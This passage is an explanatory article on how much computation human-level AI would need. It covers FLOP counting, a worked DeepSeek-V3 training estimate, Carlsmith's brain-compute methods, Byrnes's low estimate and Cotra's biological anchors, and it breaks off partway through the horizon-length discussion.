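# How much computation human-level AI needs, and what specialised chips change

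## What is counted when people ask how much compute AI needs

Compute, short for computing power, is the arithmetic that a computer performs to build or run an AI system. Many forecasters of human-level AI first estimate how much arithmetic such a system would need, then estimate when a developer could afford it. Specialised chips affect the second estimate because they do arithmetic far more cheaply than ordinary processors. Whether they can also reduce the amount of arithmetic needed is a separate question.

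### Amounts and speeds

Computation is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers held in the computer's version of scientific notation. The total work of training a model is measured in FLOPs, while the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Researchers use FLOP/s for estimates of the brain's processing rate too. The Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). In a day at that speed it would perform about 8.5 × 10^19 operations.

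Industry also abbreviates the speed as "FLOPS", which differs from the plural "FLOPs" only in the capital S, and many papers use either spelling for an amount, according to *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021). The same confusion appears in policy writing. An appendix to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes regulatory thresholds as operations "per second" but lists values of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26, which only make sense as amounts. A speed of 10^26 FLOP/s would require about 100 billion H100s, but the five largest chip designers had shipped only roughly 20 million AI chips of all kinds by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^26 FLOPs in about twelve days.

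The two units can be used together. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites a possible limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on a cluster and another of 10^25 FLOPs on a training run. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s would perform 10^25 FLOPs in about 28 hours.

The FLOP is still an imprecise unit, because an operation on 64-bit numbers takes more work than one on 8-bit numbers. *Back to Bits* (2025) argues that a bare FLOP count no longer supports fair comparisons between machines. The usual practice, however, is to count all operations equally, so the number format affects the price of an operation but not the count.

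### Where the 2 and the 6 come from

A neural network is a large set of learned numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights and adds up the products to make a new list. Doing this for a whole table of weights at once is matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in a language model. The model handles text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Training sets the weights. The computer runs text through the network, measures the error in each prediction and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Inference is any later use of the trained network.

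In inference, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations per weight per token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the counting rules behind its database of AI models, counts a combined multiply-add as two operations because chip makers do so when they quote chip speeds.

Training starts with the same forward pass, which takes 2 operations per weight. A backward pass follows, and *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, derives its two parts. In one, the computer works out how the error would change with each weight, so that it can adjust the weights. In the other, it works out how the error would change with each layer's inputs, which are the outputs of the layer before, so that it can adjust the earlier layers too. Each part is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the forward one and takes another 2 operations per weight, which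 brings the total to 6. Epoch AI confirms that the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass for most layers in typical training. In the first layer, the two passes take the same number, because there is no earlier layer to adjust.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the two rules in the form that most later estimates use:

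training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters, for each token

Both leave out part of the computation in transformers, the current type of language model. In a step called attention, a transformer compares each token with the earlier ones. This comparison uses no weights of its own, so a count of weights misses it, and the computation it needs per token grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues left it out because it is small as long as the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that stands for one token) is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in view. It is no longer small for very long documents.

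### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and published nearly everything the formula needs. The model has fewer "active" parameters than total parameters because it is a mixture-of-experts. Most of its layers hold many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A small routing step scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the best matches, so the weights it skips require no arithmetic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each of these layers has 256 routed experts, of which 8 process any one token, and one shared expert that processes every token. Each token uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, or about an eighteenth according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025).

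With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the sum is

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs.

Mistakenly counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOPs. That would wrongly put the model over a legal threshold, because the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs has "high-impact capabilities" (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

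The rule of thumb implies 222 billion FLOPs per training token for DeepSeek-V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), gives about 250 billion (written as "250 GFLOPS", the abbreviation for a speed). Attention explains nearly all of the gap. By the formula in *CWM*, it takes 6 × text length × attention width × number of layers, which for DeepSeek-V3 is 6 × 4,096 × 16,384 × 61, or 25 billion FLOPs per token. The higher figure brings the training total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOPs. For texts of around 37,000 tokens, attention would require as much computation as everything else combined.

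The other way to estimate a training run's compute is from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time, the peak speed per chip and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips achieve. DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, an export version of the H100, and Zhao and colleagues report 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That again gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOPs, but the agreement is partly built in, because the reported speed was calculated by multiplying the rate of tokens by the operations per token. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides a more independent check. Its general cost model for transformers predicts 2.9 × 10^24 FLOPs and 2.5 million chip-hours, against 2.8 million reported for the full training. So the simple formula is accurate to within perhaps a fifth. The European Commission asks developers for estimates within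 30%, and Epoch AI labels estimates within a factor of three "confident".

The total depends on which computation is counted, and conventions differ. DeepSeek's figures cover the final run and leave out the earlier research and trial experiments. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer throws away. It lets developers omit safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any older model whose outputs teach the new one. The last exemption applies to DeepSeek-V3, which learned some of its reasoning from a model in the company's R1 series.

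Generating a token takes 2 FLOPs for each of the model's 37 billion active parameters, or 74 billion FLOPs. The computation used for training could therefore generate about 44 trillion tokens, three times the number the model trained on. Under these estimates the ratio is the same for any model, because training takes 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token and inference takes 2.

### Three different questions

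"How much compute does human-level AI need?" can mean how much compute the first training run to produce such an AI will use. The answer is a forecast about particular companies in particular years, because it depends on the methods and budgets developers have at the time and on how much waste they tolerate.

The question can also be about the least arithmetic that any method, known or unknown, would need. A training run can only put an upper limit on this. If a run of 10^27 FLOPs produced a human-level system, that would prove 10^27 is enough, but 10^24 might have been enough too. The minimum is probably well below what the first system uses, since engineers rarely find the most efficient way of doing something on the first success. DeepSeek-V3 gives some idea of how much computation a better method can save. It took about a tenth as many operations per training token (250 billion against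 2,448 billion) as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the same year that uses all its weights for every token, and it scored higher on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek ran.

The question can also be about running one finished copy, in which case the answer is a speed. Estimates of the brain's FLOP/s are most relevant to this version of the question. Training a model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. Zhao and colleagues mention a server costing about $10,000 that runs the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second, which works out at 1.5 trillion FLOP/s. Training the same model occupied 2,048 data-centre chips for almost two months. A low estimate of the computation needed to run a human-level system is therefore not, by itself, evidence that creating one would be cheap.

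None of the three has an answer until someone says which tasks the system must do and which people it must match. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go years before any program could hold a sensible conversation, so human-level Go and human-level office work require very different amounts of compute. Even between two similar models, the choice of test can change which one scores higher. In DeepSeek's comparison of base models, DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B by 61.6 to 49.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but lost by 40.0 to 41.5 on NaturalQuestions, a test of factual recall. If the required score on NaturalQuestions were 41, DeepSeek-V3 would fail, although it is the model that needs less compute.

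The task set also has to come with a limit on how much computation a system may use while running. Erben and colleagues observe that the link between training compute and ability has weakened since systems such as OpenAI's o1 began to do much more computation while answering. Two systems trained with the same amount of compute can now differ a good deal in what they can do, depending on how many tokens each may use on a problem.

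### What the bill is made of

Once there is a number of FLOPs, its cost in money follows from an identity:

cost = FLOPs × price per FLOP at peak speed ÷ utilisation

The middle term is what an operation would cost if the chip never paused: the hourly price of the chip divided by the operations it could perform in an hour. Real workloads fall short of that, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation for large training runs. For DeepSeek-V3's main training stage, at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the terms are these:

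| Factor | DeepSeek-V3 | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 3.7 × 10^24 | Algorithms: the design of the model, the training method, the data |
| Price per FLOP at peak speed | $0.56 per 10^18 FLOPs | The chip's arithmetic: more units working in parallel, shorter numbers, cheaper manufacture |
| Utilisation | 38.9% | The chip's memory and its links to other chips, and software that hides the delays |

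The product is $5.3 million, the figure DeepSeek published for that stage. At full utilisation it would have been $2.1 million. The difference paid for arithmetic capacity that went unused. Training time is FLOPs ÷ (speed per chip × number of chips × utilisation), so it does not depend on the price of a chip-hour. For DeepSeek-V3 it comes to 54 days. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to estimate emissions.

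Most of what specialised chips have achieved falls in the second and third rows. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, lists the features that set AI chips apart from ordinary processors: many calculations in parallel, low-precision numbers, faster access to memory, and programming languages designed for the hardware. These make AI chips tens to thousands of times more efficient than a general-purpose processor at the same calculation. Epoch AI compares two Nvidia flagships, the P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022. The H100 cost six times as much and performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar, but a model that needs 3.7 × 10^24 FLOPs needs that many on either chip.

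*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) holds the FLOPs fixed in this way. It estimates that a budget of 3 × 10^24 FLOPs, modelled on DeepSeek-V3, would cost $8–14 million with H100s and $19–32 million with the older A100s. The comparison somewhat overstates the H100's advantage, because it uses the 8-bit speed for the H100 and the 16-bit speed for the A100. With 16-bit arithmetic on both, the H100's advantage per dollar of purchase price drops from a factor of 2.3 to about 1.15. The paper also assumes 55% utilisation throughout, which for the H100 means almost three times the speed that DeepSeek got from nearly identical hardware.

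The factors are separate in the identity, but in practice changing one can change another. Suppose a chip already spends most of its time waiting for data. A new version with twice the arithmetic speed but the same memory and price would halve the price per FLOP at peak but also halve utilisation, so the total cost would not change. Shorter numbers lower the price of each operation and leave fewer bytes to fetch. Mixture-of-experts reduces the FLOPs, but all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters still have to sit in memory, and tokens have to travel between the chips that hold their experts. Zhao and colleagues calculate that when the model runs across many chips, the speed of the links between them sets the upper limit on how fast it can produce text.

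## How much computation the human brain does

The human brain can do every task included in definitions of human-level performance, so the amount of computation it does can be used to estimate how fast a computer must be to run a human-level system. Few academic papers address the brain's computation directly, and many published figures are informal. The standard reference is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

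Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task that a typical human brain can do. One example is reviewing a randomly chosen paper submitted to *Nature*, within a week, as well as an average reviewer. The number does not have to be the smallest possible. A brain-based estimate can show that some speed is sufficient without showing that it is necessary, just as counting the bricks in an old bridge shows that this many are enough for a bridge, but not how few would do.

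He uses four methods, based on the signals between brain cells, a brain region whose function a computer can reproduce, the brain's energy use, and its internal communication.

### Counting signals at synapses

The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, the cells that carry most of its signals. A neuron receives input through branches called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon. The axon ends at junctions with other neurons, called synapses, where the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of that effect, called the synapse's weight, changes as the brain learns.

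Carlsmith gives most attention to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to reproduce this signalling. A process inside a cell affects behaviour only if it changes the signals that the cell sends out, so a model can leave out everything else. The core of the estimate is a product of three numbers:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOPs per spike = FLOP/s

low end: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13

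high end: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17

Estimates of the number of synapses in the brain use the textbook figure of 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. This figure is uncertain because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and decay soon after death.

Neurons fire less often than many people assume. Some can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals mostly show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and these recordings may over-represent active cells. Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy that spikes use. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and estimated the average in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.16 spikes per second. If the true average were 10, the high end of the computation estimate would rise to 10^18.

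The assumed spike rate explains much of the difference from older estimates. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. With 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same connections would give 10^13 to 10^14. In 2005 Kurzweil gave an upper bound of 10^19 for a simulation that captures an individual's personality, allowing 1,000 calculations for each spike at a synapse.

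At the low figure of one FLOP per spike, the computer only adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. It does not have to multiply, because a spike either arrives or does not. The numbers can be short, since estimates of the precision of a synapse or a membrane voltage are mostly below 7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. The high figure of 100 FLOPs allows for complications. In 2010, for example, Sarpeshkar counted 40 FLOPs for how a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds.

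The weakest assumption is that a synapse needs no computation while it is idle. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that means 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, before multiplying by the FLOPs per update.

### Detail inside neurons

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this looks like a small addition. But a model may have to check every neuron a thousand times a second, while a synapse receives a spike at most about once a second, and the two effects roughly cancel. The cost then depends on how detailed a model of the neuron has to be. Carlsmith scales several models up to 100 billion neurons:

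| Model of one neuron | FLOPs per step | Length of step | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from artificial neural networks, which sets negative totals to zero | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces the main firing patterns | 13 | 1 ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the membrane | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |
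| Deep neural network trained to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron | 10^7 | 1 ms | about 10^21 |

More detailed models exist, and there is no natural level of detail at which to stop. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, although they were not a random sample.

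The strongest evidence for a high figure is the deep network in the table, from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020). They took a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its output from its inputs. The networks needed seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the simulated neuron's NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so the difficulty came from the way these receptors make inputs interact in the dendrites. The seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one cell, or 2 × 10^21 for a brain.

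That is an upper bound on the computation needed to imitate the cell, and Beniaguev and colleagues thought a much smaller network might be enough. They trained their network to match voltage and spike timing to the millisecond, which the brain's tasks may not require. A system can also take a lot of computation to predict without doing useful computation itself. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing directly whether a neuron does that much useful computation, by teaching a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be powerful evidence for the high figure.

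Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued by contrast that the branching structure of dendrites adds a limited amount of computation. Much of what dendrites do is add up groups of inputs and apply a simple nonlinear function to each total. If an addition takes 1 FLOP and a nonlinear function takes 10, a neuron that sums 1,000 inputs and applies one function needs 1,010 FLOPs. If it first handles the inputs in 10 groups of 100, each with its own function, it needs 1,120. A tree cannot have more groups than inputs, so the increase cannot exceed a factor of about 11. The argument works best for models that already process every input at every time step. In a model that computes only when spikes arrive, updating hundreds of groups each millisecond could still multiply the total by 100 or more.

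Carlsmith judges that the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, so the computation for firing decisions stays within 10^17 FLOP/s. He expects learning to fit within the same range because many of its processes are slow, but he calls it a significant source of uncertainty. Other signals, such as hormones and electric fields, tend to be slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

Nobody can yet check these judgements against a working model of even a simple nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but no simulation behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Researchers cannot record everything a neuron receives, and they do not know what task most circuits perform. These gaps seem to be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of FLOP/s.

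### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measures how much computation the computer needs for that job, and scales the result up to the size of the whole brain. This avoids having to decide which details of the brain matter.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computation from that of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, estimated that a program could do the same with 10^9 calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the brain. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith finds scaling factors between 10^3 and 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's retina estimate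 by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain.

The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate motion, signal that something expected is missing and adapt to changes in light. Deep networks trained to predict the output of retinal cells need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's estimate. Knowing what a region does has therefore not settled how much computation it needs. Scaled up to the whole brain, the network figures give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith treats as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 is too low. The networks may use far more operations than the job requires, and the retina is more specialised and less able to learn than most of the brain.

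The same method can start from the visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOPs per image, so it would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match people, who can recognise about ten images per second. The visual cortex holds perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by neuron count would put the whole brain at only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s.

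That figure is too low, because classifying images is a small part of what the region does. It also contributes to movement, prediction and learning. In addition, classifiers of that time made errors that people do not. Nobody knows how large a part classification is, which is the weak point of the estimate. If it were a thousandth of the work, the total would be 10^14 to 10^15. Carlsmith treats the visual cortex as weak evidence that the range based on synapses is not much too low.

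### The energy limit

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much computation that power can support. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so with 20 joules per second the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. A 2016 calculation by Anders Sandberg, which Carlsmith cites, gives 1.6 × 10^22 because it uses a minimum energy less than half the correct value.

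Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that a computer needs no more than about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. This assumption is the weakest step, because a computation can in principle proceed without erasing anything, and Landauer's principle puts no limit on such steps. Carlsmith does not consider the method airtight, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit, and several of the experts he consulted were quite confident of this.

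The brain probably operates far below the limit. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and neurons use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Dividing the limit by those factors gives roughly 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP/s, though this still depends on the doubtful conversion from bits to FLOPs. One reason for the gap, according to Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), is that the brain uses much of its energy to move spikes along axons, which transports information without computing anything.

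The brain's low energy use is also separate from the number of operations it performs. A computer that needed a thousand times the brain's power for the same work would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $2 an hour, which Byrnes points out is well below his local minimum wage.

### Communication between neurons

The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts, a research group, used a measure called traversed edges per second, which counts how many links in a network a machine can follow each second. It estimated that the brain traverses between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 edges per second. A small sample of computers traversed about 1.7 billion edges per second for each trillion FLOP/s, or one edge for nearly every 600 FLOPs. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform between about 10^16 and a few times 10^17 FLOP/s.

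There is little reason to expect the brain to have the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as a computer. Engineers choose that ratio based on what the hardware for each costs, and evolution worked under different constraints. Carlsmith discusses the communication method only briefly and has not vetted its estimates.

### What Carlsmith concludes

Carlsmith thinks it "more likely than not" that a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s could match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. That wording allows for a chance of almost 50% that more is needed. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed, a million times as much, at less than 10%.

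He settles on the middle of the synapse range partly because he finds the reasons to go lower more convincing than the reasons to go higher. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's activity, so modelling every cell may be unnecessary. Evolution also had to build the brain from slow parts, within tight limits on volume and energy, and could never redesign it from scratch. But he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

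A single H100 almost reaches 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak speed, but that does not make it a human-level computer. The estimate assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. It also assumes that the right software exists, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create. For a neural network, creating the software means training it, and he leaves estimates of the compute for training to other work.

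### The case for a gaming computer

Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems modelled on the brain, argues for a lower figure. He estimates what hardware could run an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, about three years after the method for building one becomes widely known. He gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed, and an 85% chance that a gaming PC from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better. Public forecasts at the time were much higher. The median forecast on the site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for an AI on par with humans, measured five years after its first demonstration.

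His calculation starts from the synapse estimate and leans towards the lower value of each input. He prefers 10^14 synapses because the higher count assumes that all neurons have as many connections as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. He thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1, and that one FLOP per spike is enough. Multiplying these values gives 10^13 FLOP/s. He allows that the firing rate could be 1 spike per second, which would raise the estimate to 10^14 FLOP/s. The RTX 4090 can perform 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is within this range.

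Byrnes then argues that even this estimate is too high, because nobody would need to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which takes vastly more computation. He would cut the estimate by a factor of perhaps 100, though he says he has no justification for that number.

In December 2025 Byrnes added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful software copy struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, while good-enough versions had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The clock speeds of those PCs differ by a factor of 120, close to the factor that Byrnes proposed. But the people who wrote the efficient versions knew what the console was supposed to do, and nobody has the equivalent knowledge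 about the brain. Byrnes's first doubt about his own conclusion is that researchers may miss an important principle and make up for it with brute-force computation.

### How much memory a brain-like system needs

An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, far too little to store a number for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses. Byrnes argues that the card does not need to store that much, because an adult brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information (roughly 10 gigabytes), or a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

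He reaches this figure by comparison with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He guesses that GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could be compressed to 100 gigabytes with little loss, and would still hold 100 times as much of the relevant knowledge as any person has. A person's knowledge of that kind would then take 1 gigabyte. If it occupies about a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds 10 gigabytes. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate 10 gigabytes.

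The brain might need so many synapses for so little information because a synapse both stores a weight and does calculations. A fact that is used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. For example, the part of the visual cortex that detects edges has to learn the same skill separately for each small patch of the visual field, while a program can store it once.

The card can read its memory at 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could read 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second. Byrnes considers that ample for thinking at human speed, especially since people seem to use only a small part of their memory at any moment.

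In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections. He raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, or about a trillion bits, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly knew some 9,000 books almost word for word. Those books would take about 3 gigabytes as compressed text, and Peek had also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes also accepted that he had confused the information a system has learned with the capacity it needs for learning. A large network may keep faint traces of many possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, in case later evidence supports one.

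Byrnes left his probabilities unchanged, saying he had already allowed for errors of this size. The first correction still matters for the gaming PC, because 100 gigabytes of information would need five cards instead of one. Speed is less of a problem, since five cards, each reading its own share, could go through the whole store about 50 times a second. The second correction is harder to dismiss, because Byrnes himself believes a human-level AI would have to keep learning while it works.

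### Objections from readers

One commenter on the post objected that the card's peak speed does not apply to brain-like computation. Graphics cards reach that speed only on dense matrices, in which nearly every entry is nonzero. The brain's connections are sparse, since most pairs of nearby neurons have no synapse between them. Storing these connections as dense matrices would mean filling the gaps with zeros, which the commenter estimated would turn 10^14 synapses into at least 10^15 entries. The computer would have to process every entry at each step, whether or not a spike had arrived, which at 100 steps per second takes at least 10^17 FLOP/s.

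The commenter added that a chip running a single brain would use each weight only once after fetching it. At about one byte per operation, 10^14 operations per second would require 10^14 bytes per second, which is the memory bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s.

Both points are sound if the goal is to copy the brain's network onto a graphics card. Carlsmith had noted the problem of multiplying by zero, which he regards as an engineering challenge that other chips might solve. Byrnes replies that an AI does not need the brain's wiring. He compares GPT-3 with the tenth of the cortex he thinks does similar work. At 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, this tenth would perform 3 × 10^12 FLOPs in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. He estimates that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 FLOPs, ten times fewer.

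That figure is about right for the forward pass alone. With the backward pass, the rule of 6 FLOPs per parameter gives about 10^12 FLOPs, so the advantage falls to a factor of three. GPT-3 was also much worse at reasoning than an adult. Still, the comparison makes it plausible that a dense network can do some of what the brain does without needing much more computation.

Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI accelerators, thought memory would be the real constraint. With 68 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and one byte per connection, a brain has 68 terabytes of weights. The engineer estimated that 960 Nvidia A100s could hold them, and that the chips would cost $24 million. Byrnes answered that existing models for language, speech, vision and movement work with 100 to 100,000 times less memory. The engineer agreed that a human-level system would probably not need exactly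 68 terabytes, but maintained that one RTX 4090 would not be enough.

A third reader questioned the comparison with language models, which assumes that a model from 2022 already stores everything needed for human-level language. That is close to what the argument is supposed to establish. There may also be a trade-off between memory and computation. The researcher Jacob Cannell told Byrnes that if human memory is highly compressible, a system that stored it in compressed form would need more computation to use it.

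David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, also arrives at 10^17 FLOP/s, but by counting more computation at each synapse. Dalrymple accepts 10^14 synapses and allows about 1,000 operations per synapse per second, most of them for learning and memory. In Dalrymple's view, each small compartment of a neuron has around ten interacting quantities that change about 100 times a second and help to determine what the synapse learns. Dalrymple would give a much lower figure for a brain that only used what it had already learned.

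DeepSeek-V3 is a more recent comparison, although it is not a human-level system by Byrnes's standard. At 20 tokens per second it needs about 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a fiftieth of the RTX 4090's peak. Its 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, a hundredth of the engineer's figure for the brain but 28 times what the card can hold.

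## Training requirements inferred from lifetimes and evolution

Carlsmith estimated how fast a computer must be to run a finished system. The computation needed to train one also depends on how much experience it must learn from. The best-known estimate of this is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, by which Cotra means a model whose copies, taken together, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She expects such a model to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, so the target is close to human-level performance in most jobs, although no specific test defines it.

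Cotra asks how much compute it would take to train this model with the algorithms of 2020. She starts from quantities in nature, which she calls biological anchors. Two of them, a human lifetime and all of evolution, give a total number of FLOPs directly. For the other four, she starts from the brain's speed and calculates how much training a model of that size would need.

### From a speed to a total

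Cotra's formula for those four anchors is

training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the number of FLOPs the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person takes in per second, which for text is three or four words. P is the number of parameters. The last part of the formula, 1,700 × P^0.8, is the number of training examples. She based it on theory and data from existing networks, and it implies that a model ten times larger needs about six times as many examples. H is the length of one example in subjective seconds.

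She sets F at 10^16 FLOPs per second, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she expects human designs to be somewhat less efficient than nature's. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOPs per parameter each time they run, and a system working at human speed would run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. From these ranges she picks about 30 FLOPs per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters. The model then needs about 6.5 × 10^14 training examples, or about two per parameter, so training takes 6.5 × 10^30 FLOPs for every second that each example lasts.

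### Horizon length

H is the "effective horizon length", which Cotra defines as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A language model that predicts the next token can be graded after each prediction, so its horizon is about one token. If a model spent the equivalent of two years writing a novel and received one grade at the end, its horizon would be two years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, knows of no discussion of such horizons before Cotra's.

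The horizon matters so much because the model has to run for the whole length of every example. Cotra works through the case of a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one hour and a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOPs per subjective second:

3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOPs

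At her 2020 price of 10^17 FLOPs per dollar, that is about $200 million. Training the same model on the same number of examples would cost about $65,000 with a horizon of one second and $2 trillion with a horizon of one year.

Cotra divides the possible horizons for a transformative model into three ranges: short (one second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to 12 days) and long (12 days to 32 years). The midpoints, on a logarithmic scale, are 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. Putting these into the formula gives 2 × 10^32, 2 × 10^35 and 2 × 10^38 FLOPs. Cotra combines full probability distributions instead of single values and gets somewhat lower medians: 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38.

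Her case for long horizons starts from how quickly people learn. She doubts that researchers could write a training algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, and thinks they would more likely have to train a model until it developed an efficient learning process of its own (meta-learning). Evolution produced such a process by selecting animals over generations, each lasting months or years. Finding out which of two models learns better might also take months or years of experience.

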